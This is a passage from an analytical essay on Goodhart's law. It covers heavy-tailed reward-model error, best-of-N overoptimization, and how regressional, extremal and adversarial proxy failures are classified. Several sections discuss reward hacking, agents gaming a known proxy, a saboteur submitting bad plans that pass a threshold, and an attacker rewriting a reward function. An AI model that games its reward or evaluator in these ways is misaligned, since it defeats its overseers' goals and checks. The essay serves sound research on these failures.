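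Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy tails can defeat this penalty. Suppose the original model's rewards follow the heavy-tailed distribution in the table. If a new model gives outputs with a reward above 1,000 one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least 1, while the KL divergence is only about 0.014. If it instead gives outputs with a reward above a million one time in a million, the average rises by at least as much and the divergence drops to about 0.00003. A developer watching the divergence would see almost no change, and the outputs responsible for the gain may be no better than average. When V and X are both light-tailed and independent and V has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty instead lets the expected goal value grow without limit.

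This result concerns training under a penalty. For a wide class of rewards, including those with tails like exp(−√x), simply generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest reward can't produce a large gain without divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) derives a bound on the reward for this class that grows only as a power of log n. The bound limits how high the proxy can get but doesn't prevent V from returning to its average, so it is compatible with the theorem on heavy-tailed selection.

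In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used the models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards were approximately normal for the Pythia model on random text and for Starling on Llama's text. The result for Starling on random text was less clear. Its rewards had heavier tails than a normal distribution and one outlier, but were still consistent with a light-tailed distribution.

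Sampling is a poor way to find very rare outputs, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama and an average reward less than 0.03 higher. If the reward distribution had a heavy enough tail, a much smaller divergence would have produced a much larger gain.

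This is fair evidence that these two models gave light-tailed rewards over the range tested. It is weaker evidence about the error, because observing the error requires knowing the true goal value. Kwa and colleagues infer light-tailed error from light-tailed reward, and note that this inference has unusual exceptions. They also could not search the full space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

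Gui and colleagues later simulated best-of-N selection, which keeps the candidate with the highest proxy value out of N, for N up to 512. They used Student's t errors, which are heavy-tailed at any number of degrees of freedom. With between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, the goal value rose and then fell at every correlation they tried. With 30, it was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average. They also prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until N is around 1/δ. A developer who generates 100 answers at a time might therefore never encounter a tail defect that would ruin a search through a million answers.

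"Heavy-tailed" does not mean the same thing in all of the newer measurements. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, then estimates the tail of the reward separately for each prompt and selects more cautiously when it is heavy. It calls the tail heavy when many answers are close to the maximum. These estimates help in choosing a selection rule, but they don't test the conditions of the 2023 theorems, which concern unbounded scores.

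The 2024 measurements are hard to reconcile with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which had already found that true performance falls when developers optimize hard against a reward model. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of the goal, the theorems would rule out such a fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent, since outputs with large errors may have features that make them bad. They mention two other possibilities: a better search would find heavy tails in the open models, or OpenAI's reward models, which the earlier paper used, had heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones did not.

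### The objection to independent error

If the first explanation is right, the best-known experimental example of a proxy that stops working is not an example of the 2023 model. Readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* had already raised the general objection. In a review published with the post, one reviewer praises the mathematics but calls independence implausible, because people usually worry about proxies that behave differently in different domains. For instance, smiles on human-looking faces are ordinarily a sign of happy people, but the number of smiles would have nothing to do with happiness in a world with far more lifelike models of people than actual people. Similarly, an expert's rating of a research plan might be reliable until the plan contains very clever manipulation.

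Another reader objected to writing the proxy U as the goal V plus an error X. The equation U = V + X suggests that the proxy always contains the goal, but any two functions, however unrelated, can be written this way if their difference is called an error. For example, if U and V are independent and normal with variance 1, the proxy carries no information about the goal. The equation still holds if X is defined as U − V, but X then has a correlation of −0.71 with V and cancels the goal's contribution. The theorems therefore do not apply in a region where the proxy is completely unrelated to the goal, because the error there depends strongly on the goal.

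Thomas and Kwa had themselves called it a "really strong" assumption that independence holds and that optimization works like selection. They expected complicated plans to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to evaluate, so large values of V would tend to come with large errors. One of them later defended independence as a starting point. Some features of a plan, such as a working solution to a technical problem, raise its rating because they make the plan good. Others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise the rating without improving the plan. A simple model can reasonably treat these two groups of features as independent and add their effects, though real plans probably violate this.

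The defence works best for proxies that combine many unrelated influences, and worst for the original examples of extremal failure. Robert Wadlow's height and his difficulty in walking had the same cause, so an error in predicting his basketball ability from his height was not independent of that ability. In the circle example, the size of the error also depends on the goal, because a high U near the edge forces V towards 0.

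Independent error also cannot reproduce the most harmful extremal failures, because selection with independent error never does worse than chance on average. If X is fixed at any value x, the selected cases are those with V of at least t − x, and discarding the lowest values of V can't lower its average. This holds for every x, so it holds for all the selected cases together. By contrast, on the curve V = h − 0.1h² from the first section, raising h to 20 gives V = −20, which is far worse than leaving h alone. If the error can depend on the goal, even normal tails can produce a fall. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows this for wrong answers whose scores vary more than those of right ones.

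The theorems show that noise alone can cause one pattern that people usually call extremal. Other mechanisms can cause the same pattern, and some extremal failures are worse than anything independent noise can produce, so the theorems don't reduce extremal failure to regressional failure.

The objection matters more for the contribution claim than for the claim that the definitions are mutually exclusive. If the fall in the heavy-tailed model deserves both labels, the definitions overlap even if no real proxy has such an error. Refuting the contribution claim with this model, however, would require finding a real proxy whose error is both heavy-tailed and close to independent of the goal.

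The best recent data come from Gui and colleagues, who tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt, and compared the rewards with whether the answers were correct. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth by reward were at least as likely to be correct as the average answer. All six exceptions were in code generation. With three of the reward models, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct less often than one chosen at random, by 17.1, 16.5 and 7.6 percentage points. Error that is independent of correctness cannot cause this, however heavy its tail, so in these cases the error must have depended on whether the program was correct.

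Only one combination showed a statistically supported rise followed by a fall. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, correctness was highest when it chose between two programs and 5.9 points lower when it chose among 32. Independent noise does not explain this fall either, although the pattern resembles the heavy-tailed column of the table. Eurus was one of the six exceptions, and the eighth of programs it scored highest were correct less often than the average program.

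## Where the line between regressional and extremal failure could be drawn

Whether the failure of Eurus-RM-7B counts as extremal depends on how one separates extremal from regressional failure. Researchers have used at least three criteria: the range of past observation, the dependence of the error on the goal, and the direction the goal moves. These criteria lead to the same classification in easy cases but to different ones in harder cases.

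### Range, dependence and direction

Manheim and Garrabrant draw the line by range, as does *Embedded Agency*. A failure is extremal when optimization leaves the region where the old relationship between proxy and goal held. Reaching unfamiliar cases counts only if the relationship fails there. If the proxy and the goal follow a joint normal distribution throughout, a scout can select for ever more extreme proxy values without extremal failure.

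The criterion of whether the error depends on the goal comes from the discussion of Thomas and Kwa's 2023 model. A reader objected that the model never makes the goal worse than average. One of the two replied that they had wanted to study regressional failure, which naturally led them to assume that the error is independent of the goal. Getting outcomes far below average would have required some dependence between error and goal, and they couldn't think of a simple way to model it. The respondent classed such outcomes as extremal failure and called that type more important overall.

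*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* draws the line by whether the true score rises or falls as the proxy score rises. If the proxy is the sum of the goal V and noise X, and these are independent and normal with mean 0, the expected goal at a proxy value u is u · Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)), which always rises with u. In the experiments, the true scores rose and then fell. The paper concludes that either the noise broke these assumptions or another type of failure was present, and gives extremal failure as the likely main cause.

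It also divides the curve between the two types of failure. For reinforcement learning, it models the true score as d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. On this interpretation, the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score measures regressional failure, and the β term is mostly extremal. If developers split the training into k equal stages and trained a new reward model on fresh human feedback for each, the formula predicts a gain of βd log k. Fresh feedback would therefore reduce the extremal part but not the regressional part. However, the division depends on the assumption about noise, because independent heavy-tailed noise can also bend the curve down, and the formula would count that effect as extremal.

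A more recent paper, *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), states the criterion of direction more simply. It calls a failure regressional if the correlation weakens under optimization, and extremal if more optimization past some threshold makes the outcome worse. These definitions overlap, since a correlation can weaken while the outcome gets worse. The paper's example of regressional failure is a coding agent told to make a program fast, which writes fast code that nobody can maintain. If that code is worse than what the agent would have written with less optimization, the example is extremal too.

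### Normal errors that depend on the goal

All three criteria classify independent normal noise as regressional. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* extends the normal model to errors that depend on the goal. (It writes M = G + ξ for what is here U = V + X.) Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, with a greater than b. For a high threshold t, the paper proves that

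- the expected goal among cases with U above t is approximately t(a + c)/(a + b + 2c);
- the correlation between proxy and goal among those cases is approximately (a + c)√(a + b + 2c) / (t√(ab − c²)).

The expected goal therefore grows without limit as the threshold t rises, while the correlation goes to zero. The paper calls this combination "benign Goodhart". With a = 1, b = 0.25 and no covariance, the expected goal grows as 0.8t and the correlation falls as about 2.24/t. The correlation is 0.89 among all cases, 0.50 above a threshold of 3 and 0.21 above a threshold of 10. The expected goal is 2.7 above a threshold of 3 and 8.1 above a threshold of 10.

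The table shows what covariance changes.

| Covariance c | Expected V, high threshold t | Correlation above t | Expected V in the top 1% by proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.00t | 1.50/t | 2.31 |
| 0 | 0.80t | 2.24/t | 2.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.71t | 3.82/t | 2.52 |

The paper concludes that positive covariance raises the correlation but lowers the expected goal. The second result depends on measuring selection in points of the proxy, because positive covariance also spreads out the proxy values and makes a threshold of 10 easier to pass. If the optimizer takes the top 1% instead, positive covariance raises both.

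In the row for negative covariance, the expected goal equals the proxy value, so an optimizer who takes the proxy at face value will on average get what they expect. *Goodhart Taxonomy* has two models of regressional failure, and only the second applies here. In the first, V is predictably smaller than U. In the second, a typical case from the top few percent by proxy has a lower V than a typical case from the top few percent by goal. In this row, the top 1% by proxy have an average V of 2.31, compared with 2.67 for the top 1% by goal.

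The rows with covariance are extremal by the criterion of dependence, even though the goal rises forever and a single straight line predicts it everywhere. This is hard to accept, and the problem comes from the units. Suppose a teacher marks a test out of 20 instead of out of 10, so that every U doubles. The new proxy is 2U = V + (V + 2X), and its error, V + 2X, depends on V even if X did not. But changing the marking scale can't turn a regressional failure into an extremal one. A better version of the criterion would count a failure as regressional if some rescaling of the proxy makes its error independent of the goal. For jointly normal variables with a positive correlation, dividing U by 1 + c/a does this, so all the rows become regressional.

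### A goal that falls to its minimum

The paper's other model has an exponentially distributed goal V with mean 1 and an error that tends to be large when V is small. With shape parameter 4 and scale 1, the error exceeds x with probability exp(−V(x³ − 1)) for a given V and any x of at least 1. Averaged over V, this probability is 1/x³, so the error is heavy-tailed. An error above 20 is practically impossible when V = 1 but has a 37% chance when V = 1/8,000.

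The proxy looks respectable at first, with a correlation of 0.65 among all cases.

| Threshold t | Expected V | Share of cases above t |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 2.26 | 20% |
| 6 | 3.60 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 1.13 | 0.11% |
| 15 | 0.043 | 0.030% |
| 20 | 0.0010 | 0.013% |

Moderate selection more than triples the expected goal, but stronger selection then drives it toward 0, its lowest possible value. The paper proves that the expected goal eventually falls as 1/t³. In this example, that rate becomes accurate once the threshold t exceeds about 30. Independent heavy-tailed error can only bring V back to its average, so the dependence between the error and V makes the result much worse.

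It also reverses the effect of the tail. Lighter tails are safer when errors are independent, but here a lighter tail eventually makes the goal fall faster, because V has to be closer to zero before a large error becomes likely. At a threshold of 10, the lighter tail used in the table still gives a higher expected goal, 1.13 against 0.14 for the heavier tail 1/x². At a threshold of 20 it gives a lower one, 0.0010 against 0.0025.

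### Less error and a worse outcome

Dependence between the goal and the error can limit what selection achieves even without heavy tails. A counterexample from the 2023 discussion starts with a normal goal with variance 1 and an independent normal error with variance 4. When cases are selected for proxy values above a high threshold t, the expected goal grows as t/5. The counterexample then removes the error wherever the goal is below −1 or above 1. This raises the proxy's correlation with the goal from 0.45 to 0.52, but the expected goal no longer grows without limit as t increases.

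A case can now reach a high threshold t in two ways. Either its V is at least t and it has no error, or its V is between −1 and 1 and its error is large enough to make up the difference. For t = 10, the first way has a probability of about 10⁻²³ and the second about 4 in 10 million, so nearly all the selected cases have a V of at most 1.

The comment gives the limit of the expected goal as 0, but it is 1. Among the cases with an error, one with V = 1 needs an error of at least t − 1 to be selected, while one with V = 0 needs at least t. An error of at least t − 1 is about 12 times as likely as one of at least t when t is 10, and about 64 billion times as likely when t is 100. As the threshold rises, the selected cases therefore concentrate near V = 1, the highest value at which errors occur. The correction doesn't affect the comment's main point, since the goal stays bounded either way.

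The expected goal rises to about 0.74 at a threshold of 1.1, which a third of all cases pass, then falls to about 0.32 near a threshold of 4, which 1.8% pass. After that it climbs toward that limit, reaching 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and 0.77 at 20. With the original independent error, it would already be 2.1 at a threshold of 10.

According to the comment, optimization under light-tailed error succeeds in the independent model "for the wrong reason". Selecting on the proxy finds high values of V in that model only because the proxy overestimates high values as often, and by as much, as it overestimates low ones. Improving a reward model's accuracy on excellent answers but not on mediocre ones could therefore make heavy optimization less productive.

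### A fixed budget and no noise

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with no randomness. Two features of the world matter, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. The goal is V = x + y, neither feature can go below 0, and a limited budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Because beauty is hard to measure, the optimizer uses x alone as the proxy.

Suppose the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, where V is 6. The spare budget lets the optimizer raise x to about 3.58 without changing y, which raises V to 6.58. Beyond that point, raising x lowers y. At x = 4, y is 2 and V is back to 6. Raising x by the last quarter of a point reduces y to 0, and V ends at about 4.25. The highest possible V was 6.64, with x and y both at 3.32.

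The example is a simple case of a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020). If raising any feature uses up limited resources and the proxy ignores some features, maximizing the proxy drives every ignored feature to its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimizer could lower an ignored feature further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

Neth points out that this need not leave anyone worse off. From x = 2 and y = 2, where V is 4, the same optimization also ends at 4.25. He gives a condition under which V is sure to fall: some ignored feature starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. No feasible state with y = 0 has a V above 4.25, so the condition holds for the start with V = 6 but not for the one with V = 4. The lower bound on y also matters. If y could fall to −10, V would end at about −5.7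 from either start.

Whether the goal turns down depends on the baseline. It ends below its peak from both starting points, but below its starting value from only one. Papers that use direction as the criterion rarely name a baseline.

The failure persists under sampling, which suggests it isn't causal, even though the optimizer changes the world here. If someone chooses among states spread evenly over everything the budget allows, the expected V at a given x rises to about 5.1 near x = 3.7 and then falls to 4.25. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also classifies a proxy that ignores relevant features as extremal failure, and cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for the comparison.

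### Where the criteria disagree

An example from *Embedded Agency* shows that a higher proxy score can mean a worse outcome even when the error is independent of the goal. The goal, V, is normal with variance 1, and the proxy is V plus or minus 10, with equal probability. The error never exceeds 10 in size, so its tail is as light as possible. Yet a case that scores −8 almost certainly has V = 2, while a case that scores 8 almost certainly has V = −2. Garrabrant's advice to take the highest proxy value when the failure is only regressional is therefore sound for normal noise but not for all independent noise. *Embedded Agency* uses the example to show that a Bayesian estimate, which infers whether the 10 was added or subtracted, can do better than the raw proxy.

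The criterion of range depends on what an observer has seen, so suppose an analyst has seen 1,000 cases and knows the average value of the goal at each proxy value in those cases. The table shows the label each criterion gives, with every failure that isn't extremal treated as regressional.

| Case | Range | Dependence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal error | Regressional | Regressional | Regressional |
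| Normal error with covariance 0.25 | Regressional | Extremal, unless one rescales the proxy | Regressional |
| Error of plus or minus 10 | Regressional | Regressional | Extremal |
| Exponential goal, dependent heavy-tailed error | Extremal | Extremal | Extremal |
| Error only when V is between −1 and 1 | Regressional | Extremal | Extremal |
| Fixed budget | Extremal, if the analyst never saw the budget run out | Extremal | Extremal |

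No two columns match. The case with error only in the middle is regressional by range because its fall happens at ordinary proxy values, where the analyst has plenty of data. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as hard to notice under weak optimization and tending to appear at higher levels of optimization than regressional failure. With error only in the middle, the fall begins while a third of all cases still pass the threshold.

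Labels based on range also change with the amount of data. In the example with the exponential goal, only about one of the 1,000 observed cases would score above 10, so the analyst would miss the collapse. An analyst with a million cases would have about 1,100 above 10 and could anticipate it. The proxy and the goal are the same for both, but only the first analyst has an extremal failure. Defining extremal failure by range therefore suits a warning about extrapolation better than a classification of mechanisms.

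Direction is the easiest of the three to check, because it takes only a few measurements of the true goal at different levels of optimization. But it is weak evidence about causes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) draws on earlier work to list four shapes that an imperfect proxy can produce: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a recovery. A rule based only on whether the goal ever falls would group the last three together. Its result also depends on where the search stops. If the error is only in the middle, someone who stopped at a threshold of 1 would see only improvement.

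*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* makes finer distinctions by outcome, but its definitions also overlap. It calls the effect weak if the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum, so every strong case is also weak. Independent normal error meets the formal definitions of both "benign" and "no Goodhart", since the correlation approaches zero but stays positive. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the same names differently. In its weak regime, the correlation falls to zero and optimization becomes useless. In the normal model, the correlation also falls to zero but optimization remains useful, so a vanishing correlation alone cannot identify that regime.

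Dependence is the best of the three for a taxonomy of mechanisms, once one allows for rescaling, because it concerns how the error arises and doesn't change with the analyst's data or the strength of the search. Its main drawback is that testing it requires measuring the goal, which the optimizer usually cannot do.

### Broad and narrow definitions

Each criterion is a yes-or-no question, so any one of them, applied consistently, would make regressional and extremal failure mutually exclusive. But the published definitions use different criteria for the two, defining extremal failure by range and regressional failure by the presence of error. *Goodhart Taxonomy* also describes that error both broadly and narrowly.

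On the broad definition, regressional failure means selecting for any difference between the proxy and the goal. That covers every case in the table, including the fixed budget. There, the proxy minus the goal is −y, and maximizing x selects for a low y. Extremal failure is then a kind of regressional failure, and the definition claim is false from the start.

Taken literally, the broad definition covers even harmless proxies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its score is wrong for every answer, but it ranks the answers correctly, so picking the highest-scoring of n answers also picks the best one.

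The narrow definition comes from the model that accompanies the broad one, in which the proxy is the goal plus noise. Manheim and Garrabrant assume the noise is normally distributed. Taken literally, that is too narrow, because the error of plus or minus 10 is then neither regressional nor extremal by range. Allowing independent noise with any distribution solves this problem and matches how Thomas and Kwa use the term.

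Even so, combining the narrow definition with the criterion of range leaves both an overlap and a gap. Independent heavy-tailed noise can count as both regressional and extremal if an analyst fits a straight line to ordinary cases and extends it too far. The error that occurs only in the middle counts as neither, because it depends on the goal and does its damage within the observed range. Defining extremal failure by dependence on the goal removes the overlap and the gap, but it classifies some failures as extremal that involve nothing extreme.

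### The proposal to drop regressional failure

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* would avoid the problem by removing the regressional category, on the ground that the measure gets no worse. The critic considers two more precise definitions of Goodhart's law. The looser one counts any failure to optimize a goal through an imperfect proxy, so it would keep the category. The stricter one, which counts only failures beyond the "irreducible error" that comes with an imperfect correlation, would exclude it. The critic prefers the stricter definition because "Goodhart" suggests that something has gone unexpectedly wrong. In his reply, Manheim doesn't defend the category directly but points to his later posts on selection and control, which he thought might clarify how regressional failure differs from extremal failure.

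The correlation falls at extreme proxy values, which is the obvious counterargument, but the rule for predicting the goal from the proxy stays the same. In the normal model without covariance, cases scatter around that rule with a standard deviation of 0.45 at every proxy value. The cases above 10 have nearly the same proxy value, with a standard deviation of only 0.12, so the scatter hides the trend and the correlation is 0.21. The correlation is also about 0.2 among cases with U between −0.2 and 0.2, which are far from any extreme.

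So the critic is right about normal noise, and the falling correlation is a poor reason to keep the category. A better reason is that people take proxies at face value, so it is useful to name the predictable shortfall.

The stricter definition would not exclude all noise, either. When the noise is independent and heavy-tailed, strong selection can return the goal to its average even when its correlation with the proxy is 0.71. That failure is much worse than one would expect from the correlation, so it would still count. The definition would exclude only noise with a predictable effect, which is more useful as a baseline than as a diagnosis. In a joint normal distribution, any imperfect proxy has a predictable relationship with its goal, so an analyst needs another explanation only for what goes wrong beyond that.

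## The case that adversarial gaming is another type of failure brought about by an agent

When a proxy fails by more than its correlation with the goal would predict, an agent may be gaming it. The label "adversarial" then identifies who is responsible, but perhaps not how the proxy failed, because Manheim and Garrabrant explain adversarial failure almost entirely in terms of the other three types.

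### How an agent makes a proxy fail

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" divides adversarial failure by where the agent's motive comes from. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has its own goals, which the regulator doesn't know about or doesn't worry about enough. The agent knows which proxy the regulator will select on and puts its own pressure on the system first. It can cause failure by creating extremal effects, by worsening the regressional failure that is always present, or by intervening causally in a way that changes what the regulator's optimization does.

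Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives examples that fit two of these routes. A chess engine may choose the openings in which its opponent is weakest, leading to positions that the opponent's model of the game handles badly. The opponent's failure is then extremal. The causal example is an electricity grid that sets production and prices with a known optimization procedure. The owner of a power plant can time its maintenance so that the procedure sets prices the owner likes, as Enron legally did.

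In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the motive by offering an incentive, which adds the proxy to the agent's existing goals. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India. The British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to kill for the reward, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a normal cobra effect, in which the agent finds and changes a cause of the proxy that the regulator had never seen vary, such as breeding.

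In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects, which produces extremal failure or makes regressional failure worse. Suppose a basketball club pays a scouting agency according to the height of the players it finds. The agency will look through far more teenagers than the club did, and some of the tallest it finds will have pituitary disorders.

The paper uses the same equation for the agent's new goal in both cobra effects, adding the regulator's proxy to the old goal. The agent's motives are therefore the same in both, and the effects differ in whether the agent intervenes or selects. This distinction also separates causal failure from regressional and extremal failure when the regulator acts alone.

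The paper's opening definitions make adversarial and causal failure mutually exclusive. They keep the recruit's lie about his height out of the causal category because he, not the regulator, had acted. The agent also acts in a normal cobra effect, yet Manheim and Garrabrant later describe it as "a form of causal Goodhart using metric manipulation". This conflicts with the opening definitions because it makes a normal cobra effect both adversarial and causal.

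Manheim went further in the second direction. His 2019 paper still lists four basic failures, but it leaves out adversarial failure and counts the two kinds of extremal failure separately, alongside regressional and causal failure. He defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent harms its own outcome because of what other agents do, whether or not those agents are hostile. Either the agent's objective no longer matches its goal, as in regressional and extremal failure, or the relationship it has learned between actions, metric and goal has changed, as in causal failure.

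He names five kinds: accidental steering, coordination failure, adversarial misalignment, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option. In an earlier post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, he had called the 2018 treatment of adversarial failure incomplete. He hoped his five kinds would cover everything without overlapping, but wasn't sure of either. In a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, he was more definite: "all multi-agent failures are actually single agent failure modes", caused by misaligned goals or failures of coordination.

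Goal co-option is a hard case for this claim. An attacker who breaks into a system and rewrites its reward function has not exploited noise or pushed the system into unfamiliar conditions. Metric manipulation is the closest match, but it means setting a proxy's value, whereas the attacker replaces the proxy. One could reply that this is not a Goodhart effect, because the damage came from the break-in rather than from optimization. Manheim's claim is more convincing for adversarial misalignment, which Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate with a small model.

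### A metric that is useless on its own

The model takes its name from Campbell's law, which says that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more prone it becomes to corruption. The regulator's proxy is U = V + X, as before, and the agent has a separate goal, W. After seeing the proxy, the agent chooses its own metric, S = W · X, which is its goal multiplied by the regulator's error. (In the paper's notation, M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A · X.) The agent keeps the cases with a high S, and the regulator then selects from those by U.

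Let V, X and W be independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. S looks like a poor choice of metric, because its correlation with W is zero. It is high when W and X are both high, but just as high when both are very negative, so half of the cases with a high S are bad for the agent. (The paper allows the noise any mean, but the correlation is zero only if the mean is zero. With a mean of 1 it would be 0.71.)

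Now suppose the regulator keeps only the 7.9% of cases in which U is at least 2. A high U usually comes with a high X, so this removes nearly all the cases in which X is negative. In the remaining cases, S is high mainly when W is high. Among these cases, E[X] is 1.319 and E[X²] is 2.320. Because W is independent of U, the correlation between S and W in these cases is E[X]/√E[X²], or 0.87.

The next table shows what happens when the agent selects first. The last two columns give averages among the cases that then pass the regulator's threshold of 2.

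| Cases the agent keeps | Share of all cases | Correlation of U and V among them | Expected V, if U ≥ 2 | Expected W, if U ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.71 | 1.32 | 0.00 |
| S ≥ 0 | 50% | 0.71 | 1.32 | 0.74 |
| S ≥ 1 | 10% | 0.55 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| S ≥ 2 | 3% | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1.60 |

The expected value of the agent's goal stays at 0 if either the regulator or the agent selects alone. The agent gains only when the regulator discards the half of the agent's cases that the agent doesn't want, which is why Manheim later called S "a purely parasitic choice".

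Manheim and Garrabrant write that even weak selection by the agent hijacks the regulator's selection. The second row partly supports this, because the agent gains 0.74 by discarding the cases with a negative S. But the regulator loses nothing. The distribution of X and the relationship between proxy and goal are both unchanged, so by their definition no Goodhart effect has occurred yet.

Stronger selection harms the regulator. Keeping only the cases with S of at least 1 mostly removes cases in which X is close to zero, which raises the variance of the error from 1 to 2.28. The error is still independent of V, averages zero and has a light tail. An analyst who saw only U and V would diagnose regressional failure with a noisier proxy than usual, but seeing the agent at work would change the diagnosis to adversarial failure.

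Both would be describing the same loss of 0.31, the difference between 1.32 and 1.01, so a single contribution fits the statistical description of one type and the agent-based description of another. Unlike the bribed assistant in the earlier example, who introduced errors of his own, the agent here only chooses which of the proxy's existing errors will reach the regulator.

Manheim and Garrabrant add in a footnote that the agent could get the same effect by altering the causal structure, and that they doubt this difference is critical to the dynamics. If they are right, the distinction between selection and intervention matters less once an agent is involved than it does for failures with one actor.

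### Gaming as a search over actions

A stronger claim is that gaming is always extremal. An agent searches its possible actions for one that gives a high proxy value and also serves its own goal. The longer it searches, the less its chosen action resembles those on which anyone has checked the proxy. On this view the agent's separate goal is incidental, because an optimizer with no opponent will also find inputs that its own evaluator scores wrongly if it searches hard enough.

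"Goodhart's curse" is the tendency of strong optimization to select for errors in the estimate being optimized. In a comment on it, Sören Mind (2017) compared this to making adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a machine learning model. If a neural network estimates how valuable a state of the world is, an AI that can change the state will look for changes that raise the network's output, much as people who make adversarial examples do.

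Mind thought that the comparison requires an input with many dimensions. For example, suppose a proxy is 0.01 times the sum of 10,000 independent measurements, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the proxy also has variance 1. Someone who samples cases at random will need about 3.5 million of them, on average, to find one with a proxy value above 5. But an agent who can raise every measurement by just 0.05 raises the proxy by 5 without making any single measurement look unusual.

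Mind also included the winner's curse, in which the option that looks best out of many does so partly by luck. Picking the best of n data points is a crude evolutionary search through the inputs. People usually make adversarial examples by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes raise the output fastest. If this is right, regressional, extremal and adversarial failure all involve a search that tends to select errors, and they differ in what the searcher can vary and how efficiently it searches.

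But this also covers causal failure. Raising the 10,000 measurements is an intervention, so the failure is causal by Garrabrant's test. One can still call it a search by treating the possible interventions as cases that the optimizer selects among. But a coach who puts recruits in thick-soled shoes has also selected an action from those available. If that is enough to make a failure extremal, every causal failure is extremal too, and calling gaming extremal doesn't distinguish it from any other causal failure.

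In *The Goodhart Game*, John_Maxwell (2019) objects to the comparison for a different reason. An adversary chooses an input because the system handles it badly, while an optimizer chooses one to maximize something and may or may not land on an input that its evaluator gets wrong. Maxwell thinks the two have little in common except that the system makes mistakes on some inputs.

An adversary can exploit those mistakes wherever they are. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time, and an attacker has an unrelated classifier that is right 99.9% of the time. The attacker only has to look for inputs on which the two disagree. The less accurate classifier is wrong in about 10 of every 11 such cases.

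The difference in aims also matters when both agents search the same number of plans. Suppose there are 10,000 plans, with V and X independent and normal with variance 1, and the regulator approves any plan with U of at least 2. About 790 plans qualify, and their average V is 1.32. An honest optimizer picks the plan with the highest U, which will have a U of about 5.4 and a V of about 2.7. A saboteur who can see both V and X will submit the qualifying plan with the lowest V, which will typically have a V of about −1 and a U only a little above 2.

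The saboteur's plan isn't extreme on the proxy, so a cap on the proxy values the regulator accepts would not exclude it. Its error of about 3 is rare, but that is a weak reason to call the failure extremal, because the regulator can't see the error and the honest optimizer's plan has one of about 2.7.

In this example, the optimizer and the saboteur have the same proxy and the same 10,000 plans, but they end up nearly four points apart on the goal. This also counts against a summary in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), which describes research on reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high reward without doing what its designers wanted, as showing that the gap between proxy and goal is a property of the proxy and not of the optimizer's intent. The summary is partly right, because the proxy must contain errors before anyone can exploit them.

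### Responding to a known proxy

An agent has to know or guess what a proxy is to game it. In the Campbell's-law model, suppose the regulator secretly switches to a proxy whose error has the same variance but is independent of X. The regulator's expected goal then returns to 1.32 and the agent's returns to 0, however strictly the agent selects on S. The ordinary regressional shortfall remains, but the agent no longer adds to it.

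*Strategic Classification* (2015) models gaming as a game between a party that wants to learn a classifier and the party being classified. It notes that people often cite the risk of gaming as a reason to keep classifiers secret, for example in credit scoring. But secrecy may not last, since, as Manheim points out, an opponent can learn the victim's model using techniques for "stealing" machine learning models.

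If a failure disappears when the proxy is secret, the agent's knowledge of the proxy must have been one of its causes, but that doesn't make the failure a separate mechanism. Training the careless assistant to use a tape measure would also remove his errors, but the errors he made without it would still be noise.

The pattern of errors is more informative. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model of manipulated data, a statistician uses honest data to estimate a formula that predicts an outcome from some characteristic, then publishes the formula. Each later agent maximizes the predicted outcome minus the cost of inflating the characteristic. If the formula has slope b and inflating the characteristic by a costs ca²/2, every agent chooses a = b/c. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.25, each agent inflates the characteristic by 2, which raises the agent's predicted outcome by 1 at a cost of 0.5.

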